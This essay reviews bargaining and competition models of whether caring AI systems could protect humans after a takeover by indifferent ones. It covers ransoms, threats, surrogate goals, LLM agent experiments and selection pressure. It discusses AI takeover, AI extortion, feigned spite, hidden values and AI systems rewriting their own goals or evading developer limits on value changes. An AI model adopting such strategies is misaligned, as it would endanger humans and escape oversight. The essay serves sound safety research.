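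But if one of them refused, the other two would still gain by paying 22 between them. A system that expects them to give in will therefore refuse. The pledges work only if the other two cannot go back on the condition. Software might make the condition binding. DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* describes earlier research showing that computer agents that can see each other's commitments can cooperate in prisoner's dilemmas by making their promises conditional. The paper extends this approach to agents that also have private information.

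A pooled fund is simpler, since its members pay regularly and a manager buys restraint wherever it is needed. But joining is voluntary too, and caring AI systems that don't join still benefit when the fund protects humans. To attract members, the fund would need to offer them something it could deny to others, such as defence against theft. In a paper on war between AI systems and humans, the philosopher Simon Goldstein imagines AI systems pooling money for research that benefits them all, then setting up police forces, and finally collecting taxes by force. Such a government could make every caring AI pay its share, but indifferent AI systems would have no reason to vote for a tax that protects humans.

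### The cost of human survival

All this assumes that caring systems can afford the price. Nate Soares and the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagree about whether AI systems would spare humans, but their main disagreement is not about how much this would cost.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that a completely indifferent AI would use both the Sun's energy and the energy stored in living things, since it does not have to choose between them. The AI would also have reason to fear that humans might build a rival. Christiano replies in a comment that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. The main drawback of sparing them is that the AI would have to expand more slowly to keep Earth habitable, which Christiano guesses would delay it by closer to a month than a year. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year,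 and most societies would spend more than that on many goals, such as helping aliens or treating fictional characters well. Christiano concludes that even a very slight concern for humans would outweigh the gain from killing them.

Soares doubts that an AI would have even that much of the right kind of concern, because he thinks instilling it is almost as hard as fully aligning an AI. He does not rule out a small future for humans, perhaps on an asteroid converted into a computer or in an alien zoo.

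Trade makes it less important that every AI care about humans. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt, argues that an AI might keep humans alive because others pay it to. Even a tiny fraction of powerful beings could be enough if they cared about humans and spent a reasonable share of their resources on them. Greenblatt includes aliens as well as AI systems, and also counts "acausal" trade, in which parties that can never communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do. A caring AI in the same economy could pay the other AI systems directly.

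Greenblatt estimates that keeping humans physically alive would cost well under a billionth of the resources that AI systems could eventually reach. Suppose the cost is exactly a billionth, and that a caring AI owns 1 per cent of those resources and would spend 1 per cent of its share on humans. Its budget is then 100,000 times the cost to the indifferent systems, which is more than enough for a deal, even though they could charge it half of that budget under the formula for equal bargaining power.

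Greenblatt roughly estimates that after a takeover by misaligned AI systems, there would be an 85 per cent chance that the systems had at least a small motive to keep humans alive, either their own or because others paid them. He puts the chance that a small motive would not be enough at 20 per cent. After allowing for other dangers, such as killing that helps the AI systems seize power, he estimates a 25 per cent chance of human extinction, with about half of all people dying on average. A commenter who accepts the basic argument puts the chance of even a little concern for humans at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, most of it from possible trade with aliens.

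One of Greenblatt's exceptions is an AI so impatient that it would lose more than a millionth of what it values by waiting a month. Another is a race between AI systems that fail to coordinate, which is a particular danger in an economy run by many of them. Suppose two systems are racing to claim 100 units, and keeping humans alive means waiting a month. If both wait, or neither does, each gets about 50. If only one waits, it gets 40 and the other gets 60. They lose almost nothing if both wait, but either could gain about 10 units by going ahead while the other waits. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AI systems the most likely reason for humans to die after a takeover, because moving a few days faster can win one of them a much larger share even though it adds almost nothing to the total. Soares expects such fights to be short, because he thinks one AI could quickly gain a decisive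 lead.

The tiny estimates are for what all AI systems together would give up to let humans survive if they could make binding agreements. A single AI in the middle of a race might have to give up a large part of everything it hoped to win.

### Survival, a good life and a share of the future

Humans could also survive in very bleak conditions. Greenblatt points out that an AI with only a slight motive to keep humans alive might boil the oceans and put people in shelters. Or it might scan their brains and run them as computer programs, which could use as little as a trillionth of all resources. Preserving Earth's environment would take more resources than keeping people in shelters, but Greenblatt thinks it would still probably take less than a billionth of the total. A caring AI with enough resources to secure human survival could therefore probably secure a decent life for humans on Earth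 too, as long as it bargained for that and not just survival.

Bargaining would do little to get humans a large share of the future, because it adds little when both sides want as much as possible of the same thing. Suppose a caring AI owns 100 of 1,000 units of a resource and wants humans to have as many as possible. An indifferent AI that wants as many as possible for itself will not give up a unit for less than a unit in return. The caring AI can give humans its own 100 units, but it cannot trade them for 200. If caring systems owned a tenth of everything, the most humans could get this way would be about the tenth of the universe that Yudkowsky and Soares mention.

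Forethought reaches a similar conclusion about trade between people with different moral views, which can achieve a great deal when one side can satisfy the other's wishes by giving up little. Its example is a minority who care about the welfare of digital minds and pay an indifferent majority to treat those minds better. The gains are likely to be small if both sides value each further unit of resources as much as the last and do not mind waiting.

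Trade can still help if the two sides value particular resources differently. Forethought suggests that some groups might value our solar system more than distant galaxies, or want resources soon in order to help people who are already alive. A caring AI could offer 50 units of distant resources for one unit on Earth, and an indifferent AI that valued both kinds equally would gain from the trade. The two might also share land in a way that suits both, such as by raising solar panels high enough for crops to grow underneath.

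### Why good bargains fail

A caring AI may be slow to pay, because it already has what it wants while the humans are unharmed. Harstad shows that this kind of delay can ruin a deal from which both sides would gain, using a model in which a buyer wants to preserve a forest that its owner could cut down. In each period, the buyer decides whether to buy the forest, and if it doesn't, the owner decides whether to cut it down. If the owner were sure of a sale, it would wait, and the buyer would have no reason to hurry. If the buyer were never going to pay, the owner would cut the forest down, so the buyer would rather pay at once. If neither side's plan can depend on the date, both have to act at random, and the owner may cut the forest down before the buyer pays.

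With the numbers from the first example, a price of 20 and a discount factor of 0.9, Harstad's formulas imply that the caring AI buys safety with a probability of one in nine each year. If it doesn't, the indifferent AI harms the humans with a probability of one in six. The probability that the humans are eventually harmed is 57 per cent, even though the caring AI values their safety three times as much as the indifferent AI values the harm. If both systems are extremely patient, the probability rises to two thirds. Harstad also finds that a larger number of interested buyers leads to more destruction, which is another reason for caring systems to act as a single buyer.

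The problem disappears if the buyer cannot avoid negotiating, so a caring AI would benefit from committing to negotiate promptly. It should also consider buying the land outright. If it rents the land each year at a similar price, there will eventually be a year when it doesn't pay and the owner destroys the forest. Harstad finds that renting is better only when guarding the land would cost the buyer a lot. Breaking a promise to pay is also dangerous. Villagers in the Solomon Islands agreed to protect dolphins in return for 2.4 million Solomon Islands dollars, received little of the money, and killed as many as 900 of the animals.

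Private information can also prevent a deal. Suppose the caring AI values human safety at 30 but does not know how much the indifferent AI would gain from harming humans. It thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that this gain is 10 and a 20 per cent chance that it is 25. If the caring AI can make only one offer, it can offer just over 25, which is sure to be accepted, and gain about 5. Or it can offer just over 10 and gain about 20 if the indifferent AI accepts, which is about 16 on average. It therefore makes the lower offer. In the 20 per cent case, the indifferent AI refuses and harms humans, although both systems would have preferred a deal at 27.

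The two systems might also fight over the land. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the bargaining model of war, which treats war as a costly lottery. Side A has a probability p of winning everything, but the fighting destroys a fraction d of it. A can therefore expect p(1 − d) from war, and B can expect (1 − p)(1 − d). Both prefer peace if A's share lies between

p(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).

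If a caring AI had only a 10 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of everything, both sides would do better from a peaceful deal that gave it between 8 and 28 per cent. With equal bargaining power it would get 18 per cent, some of which it could spend on humans. Goldstein applies the model to war between humans and AI systems of roughly human-level power, and says that it does not apply to vastly stronger systems. But even if AI systems were too strong for humans to bargain with, a caring AI comparable in strength to the others could still bargain with them.

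The peaceful range disappears if the two sides disagree too much about who would win. If one side puts its chance of winning at 70 per cent and the other puts its own at 60 per cent, they expect to get 56 and 48 per cent from war. These shares add up to 104 per cent, so no deal can give both sides what they expect from fighting. Goldstein expects such disagreements between humans and AI systems because AI capabilities are hard to measure, the two sides may reason differently, and both have an incentive to bluff.

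AI systems might find it easier to understand one another. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* suggests mutual inspection and a jointly built successor, much as Yudkowsky and Soares do. The group's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* lists the written goals of a jointly trained successor among the things AI systems might bargain over. A caring AI could try to have human safety written into those goals. But the group also gives reasons why conflict might still occur, including strategic pressures early in the development of advanced AI.

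Shifts in power make promises hard to believe. Suppose a caring AI has an even chance of beating an indifferent rival this year but only a 10 per cent chance from next year on. They are dividing 100 units a year for ten years. The winner of a war would take all the income for the rest of that period, but the war would destroy a fifth of it. The caring AI can expect 400 units if it fights now. The rival could offer it all 100 units this year, but from next year it would never need to leave the caring AI more than 28 a year. That totals 352, so the caring AI attacks. A peaceful split of 500 each would be better for both, but the rival cannot promise to honour it once it is stronger. Goldstein thinks sudden jumps in capability would be especially dangerous, because gradual changes leave more room to renegotiate.

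Some stakes, such as a dam, are also hard to divide. Usually one side can accept payment for giving up its claim. But payment doesn't work when the stake is power itself, because the side that gets the power can later take the money back. Goldstein's examples are an AI's right to improve itself and a switch that would let humans turn it off. Land could pose the same problem if whoever held it could cut off everyone else's energy.

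If fighting breaks out, humans might still survive if both sides limit it. Goldstein compares this to a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one side limits its fighting, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side prefers to hold back only if it expects the other to do so. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies coordinate on conspicuous boundaries such as coastlines. Goldstein worries that AI systems, which may have no cities or civilians of their own, would share few such boundaries with humans. Two warring AI systems might still recognise a simple rule against fighting or building on land where humans live, and a caring AI could propose such a rule before any war began.

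Humans may have little say in any of these agreements. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* compares humans to a tribe trying to play two colonial powers off against each other. The powers hate each other, but they meet far more often than either meets the tribe, so they can always make each other a better offer than the tribe can and divide its land between them. A commenter objects that partly aligned AI systems would probably form a coalition, since their shared concern for humans is the obvious thing to unite around. The commenter expects the misaligned systems to form their own coalition in response.

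## Bargaining models: threats against humans

A caring AI that will pay to keep humans safe gives others a reason to endanger them. Suppose an indifferent AI gains nothing from harming humans and would even lose 2 units by doing so, because it would have to build a useless dam across their river. The caring AI would lose 30. If the indifferent AI demands payment, and would really build the dam without it, a price P makes it better off by P + 2 and the caring AI by 30 − P. Nash bargaining makes these gains equal, so the price is 14. (Numbers without a source are again illustrative.)

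Without a caring AI, nobody would pay a ransom, so the indifferent AI would have no reason to spend 2 units on the dam, and humans would be safe from it. With a caring AI, humans are safe from the dam only if the bargaining succeeds, and the caring AI then has 14 fewer units to spend on them. By the same formula, the indifferent AI could earn a ransom by threatening any harm that would cost it less than 30 units to carry out.

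### When a threat is credible

If the caring AI refuses to pay, the indifferent AI loses 2 units by building the dam and nothing by giving up. It gives up, so the caring AI can safely refuse. Shavell and Spier (2002), in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, reach this conclusion for any threat that would leave the threatener worse off if carried out, provided the threatener cannot commit in advance. The price of 14 therefore depends on some form of commitment.

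Shavell and Spier find that a threat can succeed without commitment if carrying it out would be profitable, but only if the two sides' dealings have no fixed end. Suppose the indifferent AI threatens to build a dam that would bring it a one-time gain of 10 units. In the last year of their dealings, it would build the dam even if the caring AI had just paid, so the caring AI would not pay. Expecting no payment that year, the indifferent AI would build the dam a year earlier, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to the first. If there is no last year, the prospect of further payments can deter it from building. At a discount factor of 0.9, any yearly payment between about 1.1 and 3 units would suit both sides. If no court can enforce the deal, the caring AI should therefore pay in instalments.

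Reputation can make a threat credible even when carrying it out would hurt the extorter. In *Reputation When Threats and Transfers Are Available* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2005), an extorter faces a series of victims who don't know whether it is "tough" and always punishes refusal, or "weak" and punishes only when it gains by doing so. A weak extorter may punish an early refusal at a loss so that later victims will think it is tough. If punishing costs the extorter 2 and harms the victim by 30, the model's formulas imply that an extorter with two victims left can get the full 30 from the first if that victim believes there is at least a 1 in 15 chance that it is tough. With four victims left, a 1 in 3,840 chance is enough. (The ransom is higher than 14 because the extorter names the price and victims can only accept or refuse.) If some victims always refuse, the extorter carries out its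 threat against them.

AI systems with unfamiliar goals could easily leave that much doubt. Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) suggests that spite, a desire to frustrate others' preferences, may be more likely in AI systems trained only on games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. An indifferent AI could profit by pretending to be spiteful.

A threatener might also invest in the means to retaliate. Konrad and Skaperdas (1997), in *Credible threats in extortion*, model a gang that can invest in advance, while its potential victims are unsure whether it has. There is no extortion when potential victims are few, but when there are many, every equilibrium includes extortion and some violence. Humans might therefore be safer in this respect if very few AI systems cared about them.

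An indifferent AI could commit itself to a threat with the same kind of software that a caring AI could use to commit itself to its gifts. The software would build the dam unless a payment arrived. The indifferent AI could also visibly change its own goals so that it would hate to leave a threat unfulfilled. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) discusses this possibility. But a caring AI could use the same methods to commit itself to refusing. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an online essay, finds no obvious winner even if both sides can read each other's code, because the victim's refusal could deter the threat just as plausibly as the threat could force the victim to pay.

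Both sides might also commit to incompatible demands before either has checked what the other has done, a danger the Center on Long-Term Risk describes for AI systems. The dam then gets built, although both sides would have preferred almost any deal. Greater intelligence might not help. Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that a superintelligent Kennedy and a superintelligent Khrushchev could still have failed to resolve the Cuban Missile Crisis, because one side may mistake a real threat for a bluff or may have committed to rejecting offers it considers unfair.

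### Telling a threat from a sale

Threats and sales have the same payoff structure, because both sides do better with a deal than if talks fail. In the earlier example, the caring AI paid 20 units to prevent a solar farm that was worth 10 to the indifferent AI. Here it pays 14 to prevent a dam that would cost its builder 2. *Factors of extortion scenarios* distinguishes the two by the default, which might be what an agent would do if it simply pursued its own goals. The indifferent AI would build the solar farm if nobody offered to pay, but it wouldn't build the dam. Compared with the default, a sale leaves both sides better off, while extortion leaves the victim worse off even if it pays.

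The caring AI may not know what the default is. Suppose ten neighbours each announce a plan to dam a different river, and the caring AI values each river at 30 units. Two neighbours would each gain 10 from building a dam. The other eight would each lose 2 and are bluffing, but all ten ask for 20 not to build. Paying everyone would cost 200, while refusing everyone would mean losing only two rivers, worth 60 in total, because the bluffers would not build. The caring AI cannot tell who is bluffing, so it refuses everyone, and humans lose two rivers that it would have paid 40 to save.

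An investment can make an empty threat credible, just as better solar panels could raise the price of a sale. Suppose the indifferent AI spends 5 units on turbines that make the dam worth 1 to it instead of −2. As a way to produce electricity, the turbines are a bad investment, since they cost 5 and add only 3. But the indifferent AI would now build the dam if nobody paid it not to, so its threat no longer needs commitment, and the price rises to 15.5.

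Miller and colleagues see the same difficulty in everyday bargaining. Someone who won't accept less than $80 of a shared $100 seems close to a blackmailer, but someone who insists on $50 does not, and neither does a barista who refuses to sell a latte for less than its price. An AI that made itself unable to yield to blackmail might therefore also become unable to buy off an enemy when that was worthwhile.

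### Lambs that blackmail their mothers

Evolution can also make an empty threat credible. In a model by Bergstrom and Bergstrom, a ewe has one lamb this year and another next year. Longer nursing helps the first lamb survive, but it weakens the ewe and endangers the second. If ewes control weaning, natural selection favours the age that gives them the most surviving lambs. If first-born lambs control it, selection favours a later age, because a rare gene in the first lamb has at most an even chance of also being in the second.

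A lamb can threaten to bleat until a wolf comes if its mother stops nursing too soon. A rational lamb would not carry out the threat, so a rational ewe would ignore it. But some lambs may have genes that make them bleat whatever the consequences, and a ewe that refuses such a lamb loses it. If mutations change only one side's behaviour at a time, any weaning age between the ewe's optimum and the lamb's can persist, because lambs that demand more nursing than ewes offer get eaten, and ewes that offer less than lambs demand lose their first-born.

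Blackmail can break down if two mutations arrive together, one that makes ewes refuse and one that makes lambs submit. A ewe with both loses any first-born that did not inherit the second mutation, but those that inherited it survive. Let r be the probability that recombination, the reshuffling of genes between generations, separates the two genes. It ranges from 0 to 1/2. The pair can spread if the number of surviving lambs at the ewe's preferred weaning age, multiplied by 1 − r, exceeds the number under blackmail. If the two numbers are 1.2 and 1.1, r must be below about 0.083. If r is 1/2, the pair can spread only if blackmail cuts the number of survivors by more than half.

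In the model, greater strength does not always protect a giver from a blackmailer whose behaviour is fixed in advance. The model also suggests that AI systems might escape blackmail if copies of one system sometimes made threats and sometimes received them. A single design change could then stop the copies from both threatening and giving in, much as closely linked genes tend to be inherited together. Caring and indifferent systems built separately are more like genes that recombine freely, so a caring AI that began to refuse while indifferent systems kept making threats might only bring harm to the humans it cared about.

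Other features of the sheep model do not carry over to AI systems. A lamb's genes limit its demands because its sibling may carry them too, but an indifferent AI has no such stake in the caring AI's other projects. The lamb also threatens to harm itself, which is closer to humans going on hunger strike to get more from a caring AI. And AI systems can foresee the consequences of their strategies and agree to change them, while the sheep's strategies can change only when the right mutations arise.

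### Refusing, hiding and caring less

The caring AI's simplest defence is to refuse every ransom. If it faces only one threat, refusing loses less on average than paying 14, provided the threat has less than about a 47 per cent chance of going ahead. The case for refusing is stronger if payment would attract more threats. If nine neighbours each demanded 14 for sparing the same humans, the caring AI would have to pay 126 units to prevent a loss of 30. But Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* warns that threateners may punish commitments to refuse, to discourage others from making them. They would aim the punishment at what the victim really cares about, which here is humans.

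A caring AI could instead hide its concern, since nobody would expect a ransom for humans it did not seem to value. But Miller and colleagues expect an AI's values to show in its actions, and feeding humans would already reveal much of its concern. If AI systems can prove what they want, indifferent ones would prove their indifference to avoid threats, so the others would suspect any system that stayed silent of caring about humans. Secrecy would also make it hard for the caring AI to pay neighbours that had a real use for human land to leave it alone.

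Caring less would lower the ransom but also weaken the protection. If the caring AI valued human safety at 10 instead of 30, the ransom for the useless dam would fall from 14 to 4, but the AI would no longer outbid an owner who valued a solar farm at 15. Locking up wealth involves a similar trade-off. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests holding resources that threateners cannot use. A trust that could spend money only on food and shelter for humans could not pay ransoms, but it also could not pay for restraint.

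### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is meant to make threats harmless. Baumann imagines an agent, Alice, who makes herself care intensely that nobody creates a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Someone who would otherwise have threatened to kill her can threaten to make the sphere instead. If talks fail, the threatener makes the sphere and Alice stays alive.

In the dam example, the caring AI could come to care as much about its neighbour burning 2 units of its own money as about the dam. The neighbour could then threaten to burn the money instead of building the dam. Either threat would cost it 2 units to carry out, so it could still demand 14, but humans would keep their river if talks failed. The neighbour would have to believe that the new concern was real and have a reason to prefer the new threat. To give it that reason, the caring AI might care slightly more about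 the burning or be slightly less willing to pay to stop the dam.

The neighbour may know something that makes the dam the better threat, such as that nobody else would object to it. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models this kind of uncertainty. *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* explains that the caring AI could make the surrogate goal easier to threaten, but only by weakening its own bargaining position. For example, if burning 1 unit mattered as much to the caring AI as the dam, more neighbours would choose to burn money, and the ransom would rise to 14.5.

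*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) tested surrogate goals on language models in 101 scenarios. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours unless a restaurant owner buys a listing in its directory. In another version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. A model with a working surrogate goal should give in to both threats equally often.

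Instructing the models to treat a threat to burn money like an ordinary threat worked poorly. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked much better. So did a three-step procedure in which a model checks for a threat to burn money, rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and answers the rewritten version without seeing the original. This procedure had the smallest side effects, changing decisions about burning money where no threat was involved by at most 1 to 5 per cent, depending on the model. The models were older ones, such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. In early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so Oesterheld and colleagues had to add instructions against this.

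They leave interactions among three or more parties to future work, but several caring systems may value the same humans. If three such systems each value human safety at 12, a threat to humans pressures all three, while a threat to one system's surrogate goal affects only that system. Threateners might therefore threaten humans again. The caring systems could prevent this by adopting the same surrogate goal, but Baumann notes that each might prefer a rarer one that attracted fewer threats.

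The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that surrogate goals might work only if AI systems adopt them before making other bargaining commitments. An AI that expects failed talks to do it no real harm might first commit to greedier demands, which would give others less reason to cooperate. Developers could also accidentally prevent an AI from adopting surrogate goals if they prohibited it from changing its values without human approval and humans were later unable to give that approval.

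### Other changes of goals

Miller and colleagues discuss other ways an AI might change its goals to gain a bargaining advantage, such as acquiring a taste for revenge. These changes can backfire when others make them too. For example, two systems that each insist on 80 per cent of a prize get nothing. Others also have to believe the change is permanent, and they may suspect that a hidden program will restore the old goals.

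In one proposal, an AI changes what it hates so that its enemies' attacks serve its original goal. An AI that wants paperclips, for example, makes itself hate green ones, so that enemies trying to hurt it produce green paperclips, which still count as paperclips under that goal. Similarly, a caring AI could make itself hate blue hospitals, and its enemies might then build some for humans.

Repeated changes to a caring AI's goals could also destroy its concern for humans. In another of Miller and colleagues' examples, an AI that wants paperclips and one that wants thumbtacks form an alliance by giving both goals equal weight. They then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips. To avoid war, they adopt its goals, because they expect the extra thumbtacks to outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The paperclip AI agreed to both changes and ended up opposed to paperclips, the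 only thing it originally wanted. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI could guard against this by committing to refuse any later change that it would have rejected under its original goals.

### Whether other AI systems would punish extortion

Other AI systems could make extortion unprofitable by fining anyone who harmed humans. A fine of 10 units would raise the threatener's cost of carrying out the threat to 12 and lower the ransom from 14 to 9. A fine of 28 would reduce the ransom to zero. If the other systems could detect every threat and fined the threatener whether or not it carried the threat out, a fine of slightly more than 14 would make extortion unprofitable.

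Indifferent systems might support such fines for selfish reasons, because threats can target anything an AI values. For example, someone could threaten to smash the telescopes of an AI that cares only about telescopes. *Factors of extortion scenarios* argues that agents who don't know whether they will make or receive threats gain on average from suppressing extortion. Carrying out a threat destroys wealth, while a ransom only transfers it. If one threat in ten is carried out, and the victim then loses 30 units and the threatener 2, each threat destroys 3.2 units on average.

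That reason would not persuade a powerful AI that expected to make many threats and receive few. Others might agree with the rule but leave enforcement to someone else. The essay distinguishes between objecting to a particular threat and objecting to extortion in general. Few AI systems would object to a threat because it targeted humans, so humans would depend on the general objection to extortion. Indifferent systems might instead ban only threats against AI systems and their property, just as they might limit property law to AI owners. They would have some reason to ban threats against humans too if they did not want rivals to grow rich on ransoms, but each might also hope to collect ransoms itself.

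Punishment can also be used for extortion. *The Use and Misuse of Coordinated Punishments* (Barron and Guo, 2019) models a manager who deals with one worker after another. Workers can report a manager who doesn't pay, and later workers can punish the manager. But a worker who has done no work can demand pay by threatening a false report, so in the basic model nobody works. Similarly, an AI that could get an innocent rival fined 28 units, at no cost to itself, could demand 14 units for keeping quiet.

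Barron and Guo find that public evidence of what each worker did can solve this problem if it is accurate, but only partly if it is unreliable. Lasting relationships between the manager and each worker can also help. But *Extortion* (Konrad and Skaperdas, 1998) finds that gangs may respond to greater police protection by becoming more active, so more enforcement does not always reduce extortion.

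A rule against extortion would also do nothing about harm that is profitable in itself, such as taking human farmland for solar panels.

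## Models of competition: whether caring AI systems would keep their wealth

A caring AI needs wealth to feed humans, pay others to leave them alone or punish those who harm them. But it cannot invest what it spends on humans, while indifferent rivals can invest everything they earn. Over many years, competition might leave the caring systems too poor to protect anyone. (Numbers without a source are again illustrative.)

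### The selection argument

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks gave an early version of this argument in 2023. Natural selection requires only that individuals differ, that new ones resemble old ones, and that some kinds spread faster than others. Hendrycks expects AI systems to meet all three conditions, because companies will build many different systems, base new ones on old ones and copy those that do well. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second AI has more options, so it will generally do better. Hendrycks argues that even if some developers build altruistic systems, less altruistic ones will outcompete them.

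Selection can also remove a trait that nobody meant to remove. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up markets of twenty AI agents that ran on the same language model but had different written instructions (*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*). In one market, agents earned a fixed sum for each answer to an arithmetic problem, right or wrong, and paid for every token (a word or part of a word) they produced. The experimenters replaced bankrupt agents with altered copies of the most profitable ones. Over 25 rounds, accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent, because the agents that saved money by using fewer tokens also made more mistakes. In a market that fined wrong answers and made tokens free, accuracy rose to 94 per cent. The agents never knew the rules and received no feedback, so they could not have planned these changes.

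Concern for humans might disappear in the same way if it costs something and no customer pays for it. But Pilgrim and colleagues deliberately chose two linked traits. A trait that came with lower costs would have spread, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen to concern for humans.

A caring AI might escape selection by behaving exactly like its rivals until it has won. Joe Carlsmith examines this idea, known as the strategy-stealing assumption, in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025). An AI that wants happy people and an AI that wants paperclips can gather resources in the same way and differ only in how they finally use them. Carlsmith thinks the assumption may well be false. One possible reason is that an AI with good values has to protect frail biological humans while it competes.

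### A share of returns or a fixed sum

How much that protection holds a caring AI back depends on whether its cost grows with the AI's wealth. Suppose caring AI systems start with 10 per cent of all wealth, every AI earns a return of 20 per cent a year, and the caring ones spend 5 per cent of their returns on humans. Their wealth then grows at 19 per cent a year, while everyone else's grows at 20 per cent. With continuous growth, the ratio of caring to indifferent wealth is multiplied by e^(−0.01t) after t years, which is 0.61 after 50 years. The caring systems then hold

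(0.1 × 0.61)/(0.1 × 0.61 + 0.9) ≈ 6.3 per cent

of all wealth. They hold 3.9 per cent after 100 years and less than 0.1 per cent after 500.

Now suppose they spend a fixed sum on humans each year, equal to 1 per cent of their starting wealth. This is what they spent in the first example at the start, but now it never grows. If their starting wealth is 1, their wealth after t years is

0.95e^(0.2t) + 0.05.

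Without any spending on humans, the caring systems' wealth would be e^(0.2t), so the spending leaves them about 5 per cent poorer in the long run, and never more than that. They could set aside 5 per cent of their wealth on the first day and pay for human upkeep out of the returns for ever. Their share of all wealth would settle at about 9.5 per cent.

The systems that spend a share of their returns fall behind in wealth because they are more generous. After 50 years they spend about 13,000 times as much on humans as at the start. Humans would not need that much to live, so a caring AI that feared losing influence could spend little at first and more later. But a unit invested at 20 per cent grows to about 22,000 units in 50 years, so a very patient AI might keep humans near subsistence for generations to do more for their descendants.

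Whether a falling share matters depends on how the caring systems protect humans. If they support humans directly, even a small share of a very large economy could buy plenty of food and shelter, provided these stayed cheap. If they instead use gifts to deter indifferent systems, they need a large share of all wealth (about a quarter in an earlier example), so the initial 10 per cent would already have been too little. Paying indifferent systems for restraint may also cost more as those systems' projects become more valuable.

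A return of 20 per cent a year for 50 years is an extreme assumption, and it makes the fixed sum look cheap. At 5 per cent a year, caring systems would be about 18 per cent poorer after 50 years if they spent the fixed sum, but only about 12 per cent poorer if they spent 5 per cent of their returns.

### When human upkeep becomes more expensive

A fixed sum supports humans only if prices stay the same. Suppose the yearly cost of upkeep starts at 1 per cent of the caring systems' wealth and then grows at a yearly rate g. If the systems earn a return of 20 per cent a year, they can pay forever as long as g is no more than 19 per cent. In the long run, paying for upkeep reduces their wealth by a fraction 0.01/(0.2 − g).

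| Yearly growth in the cost of upkeep | Effect on the caring systems' wealth |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% lower in the long run |
| 10% | 10% lower in the long run |
| 15% | 20% lower in the long run |
| 18% | 50% lower in the long run |
| 20% | Nothing left after 100 years |

Land could lead to the outcome in the last row, because its supply is fixed and rents may rise as fast as output. Suppose total wealth is 100 units and yearly income is 20, of which a tenth is rent. If humans occupy 5 per cent of the land, the caring systems initially pay 0.1 units a year in rent for them, which is 1 per cent of the systems' 10 units of wealth. If that rent grows at 20 per cent a year, the caring systems run out of money after 100 years. If humans occupied half the land, the systems would run out after 10 years.

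Sparing Earth's share of sunlight could cost far less, about 4.5 parts in ten billion of AI income by Yudkowsky's estimate. Even if this cost grew as fast as the economy, caring systems with a tenth of all wealth could pay it for more than a billion years. The danger is therefore greatest while AI systems still depend on Earth's resources, of which humans use a large part. Christiano's and Greenblatt's tiny estimates of the cost of sparing humans depend on resources that AI systems would not yet have at that stage.

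Caring systems could prepare by buying land for humans early. Rising rents could not bankrupt them if they owned the land, though they would have to turn down ever larger offers from rivals. A tax on the land's market value would rise with that value, so it could still bankrupt them.

The caring systems could also try to get every AI to share the cost of human upkeep. If each paid in proportion to its wealth, all would grow at the same rate and the caring systems would keep their 10 per cent share, but someone would have to make the indifferent systems pay.

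### Limits that rivals do not accept

Limits on what a caring AI is willing to do may cost it more than human upkeep. It might refuse to pollute a river or to test a dangerous technology near people. Such limits can reduce the return on all its wealth, so the loss grows with its wealth even if upkeep is cheap. If they cut its annual return to 18 per cent while other AIs earned 20 per cent, its share of wealth would fall from 10 to 3.9 per cent in 50 years.

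Carlsmith gives further examples, such as refusing to lie or steal, and stopping to think while less cautious rivals press ahead. The hardest case is a rival with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and consume as fast as possible. Suppose AI systems are racing to settle other galaxies, and each can travel slightly faster by burning most of what it finds. An AI that wants paperclips would agree to a slower race, because it needs material left to make them. A locust-like AI would refuse, because it wants to burn resources to grow faster.

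Carlsmith admits picking the rival that suits the argument, and accepts that such systems might never arise. Competitiveness may also have no single scale. For example, a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land.

Growing slowly would also matter less if early owners could easily defend what they had. A commenter on the talk thinks there is about an 80 per cent chance that they could in space, because attackers would have to send a lot of equipment over huge distances. Competition for resources would then end once every resource had an owner, and caring systems would keep whatever share they had by then.

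Carlsmith favours some restrictions on competition, such as a ban on creating locust-like systems. But an authority strong enough to enforce them everywhere could become tyrannical or stop all progress.

### Whether trustworthiness pays

Accepting limits can also be profitable, because other AI systems may offer better terms to a partner that won't cheat them. A caring AI that spends 5 per cent of its returns on humans needs to earn about 21.05 per cent to keep up with rivals earning 20 per cent, so a small reward for honesty might be enough.

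Millidge gives reasons to expect such rewards. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that looks much the same everywhere, yet no single kind has displaced all the others. One reason is frequency-dependent selection, which means that as one type becomes more common, others gain more by specialising against it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that biologists have used the same concept to explain human cooperation and honest signalling, and calls for research on how far such ideas apply to AI. Cooperation benefits parties most when they gain from trade, meet repeatedly and remember who cheated. Millidge thinks AI systems could cooperate better than people, since they may have longer memories and be able to read one another's code.

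Very capable systems might instead calculate each time whether cheating would benefit them. Millidge points out that they would then have no need for lasting values such as honesty. They would trust each other only as long as doing so benefited them.

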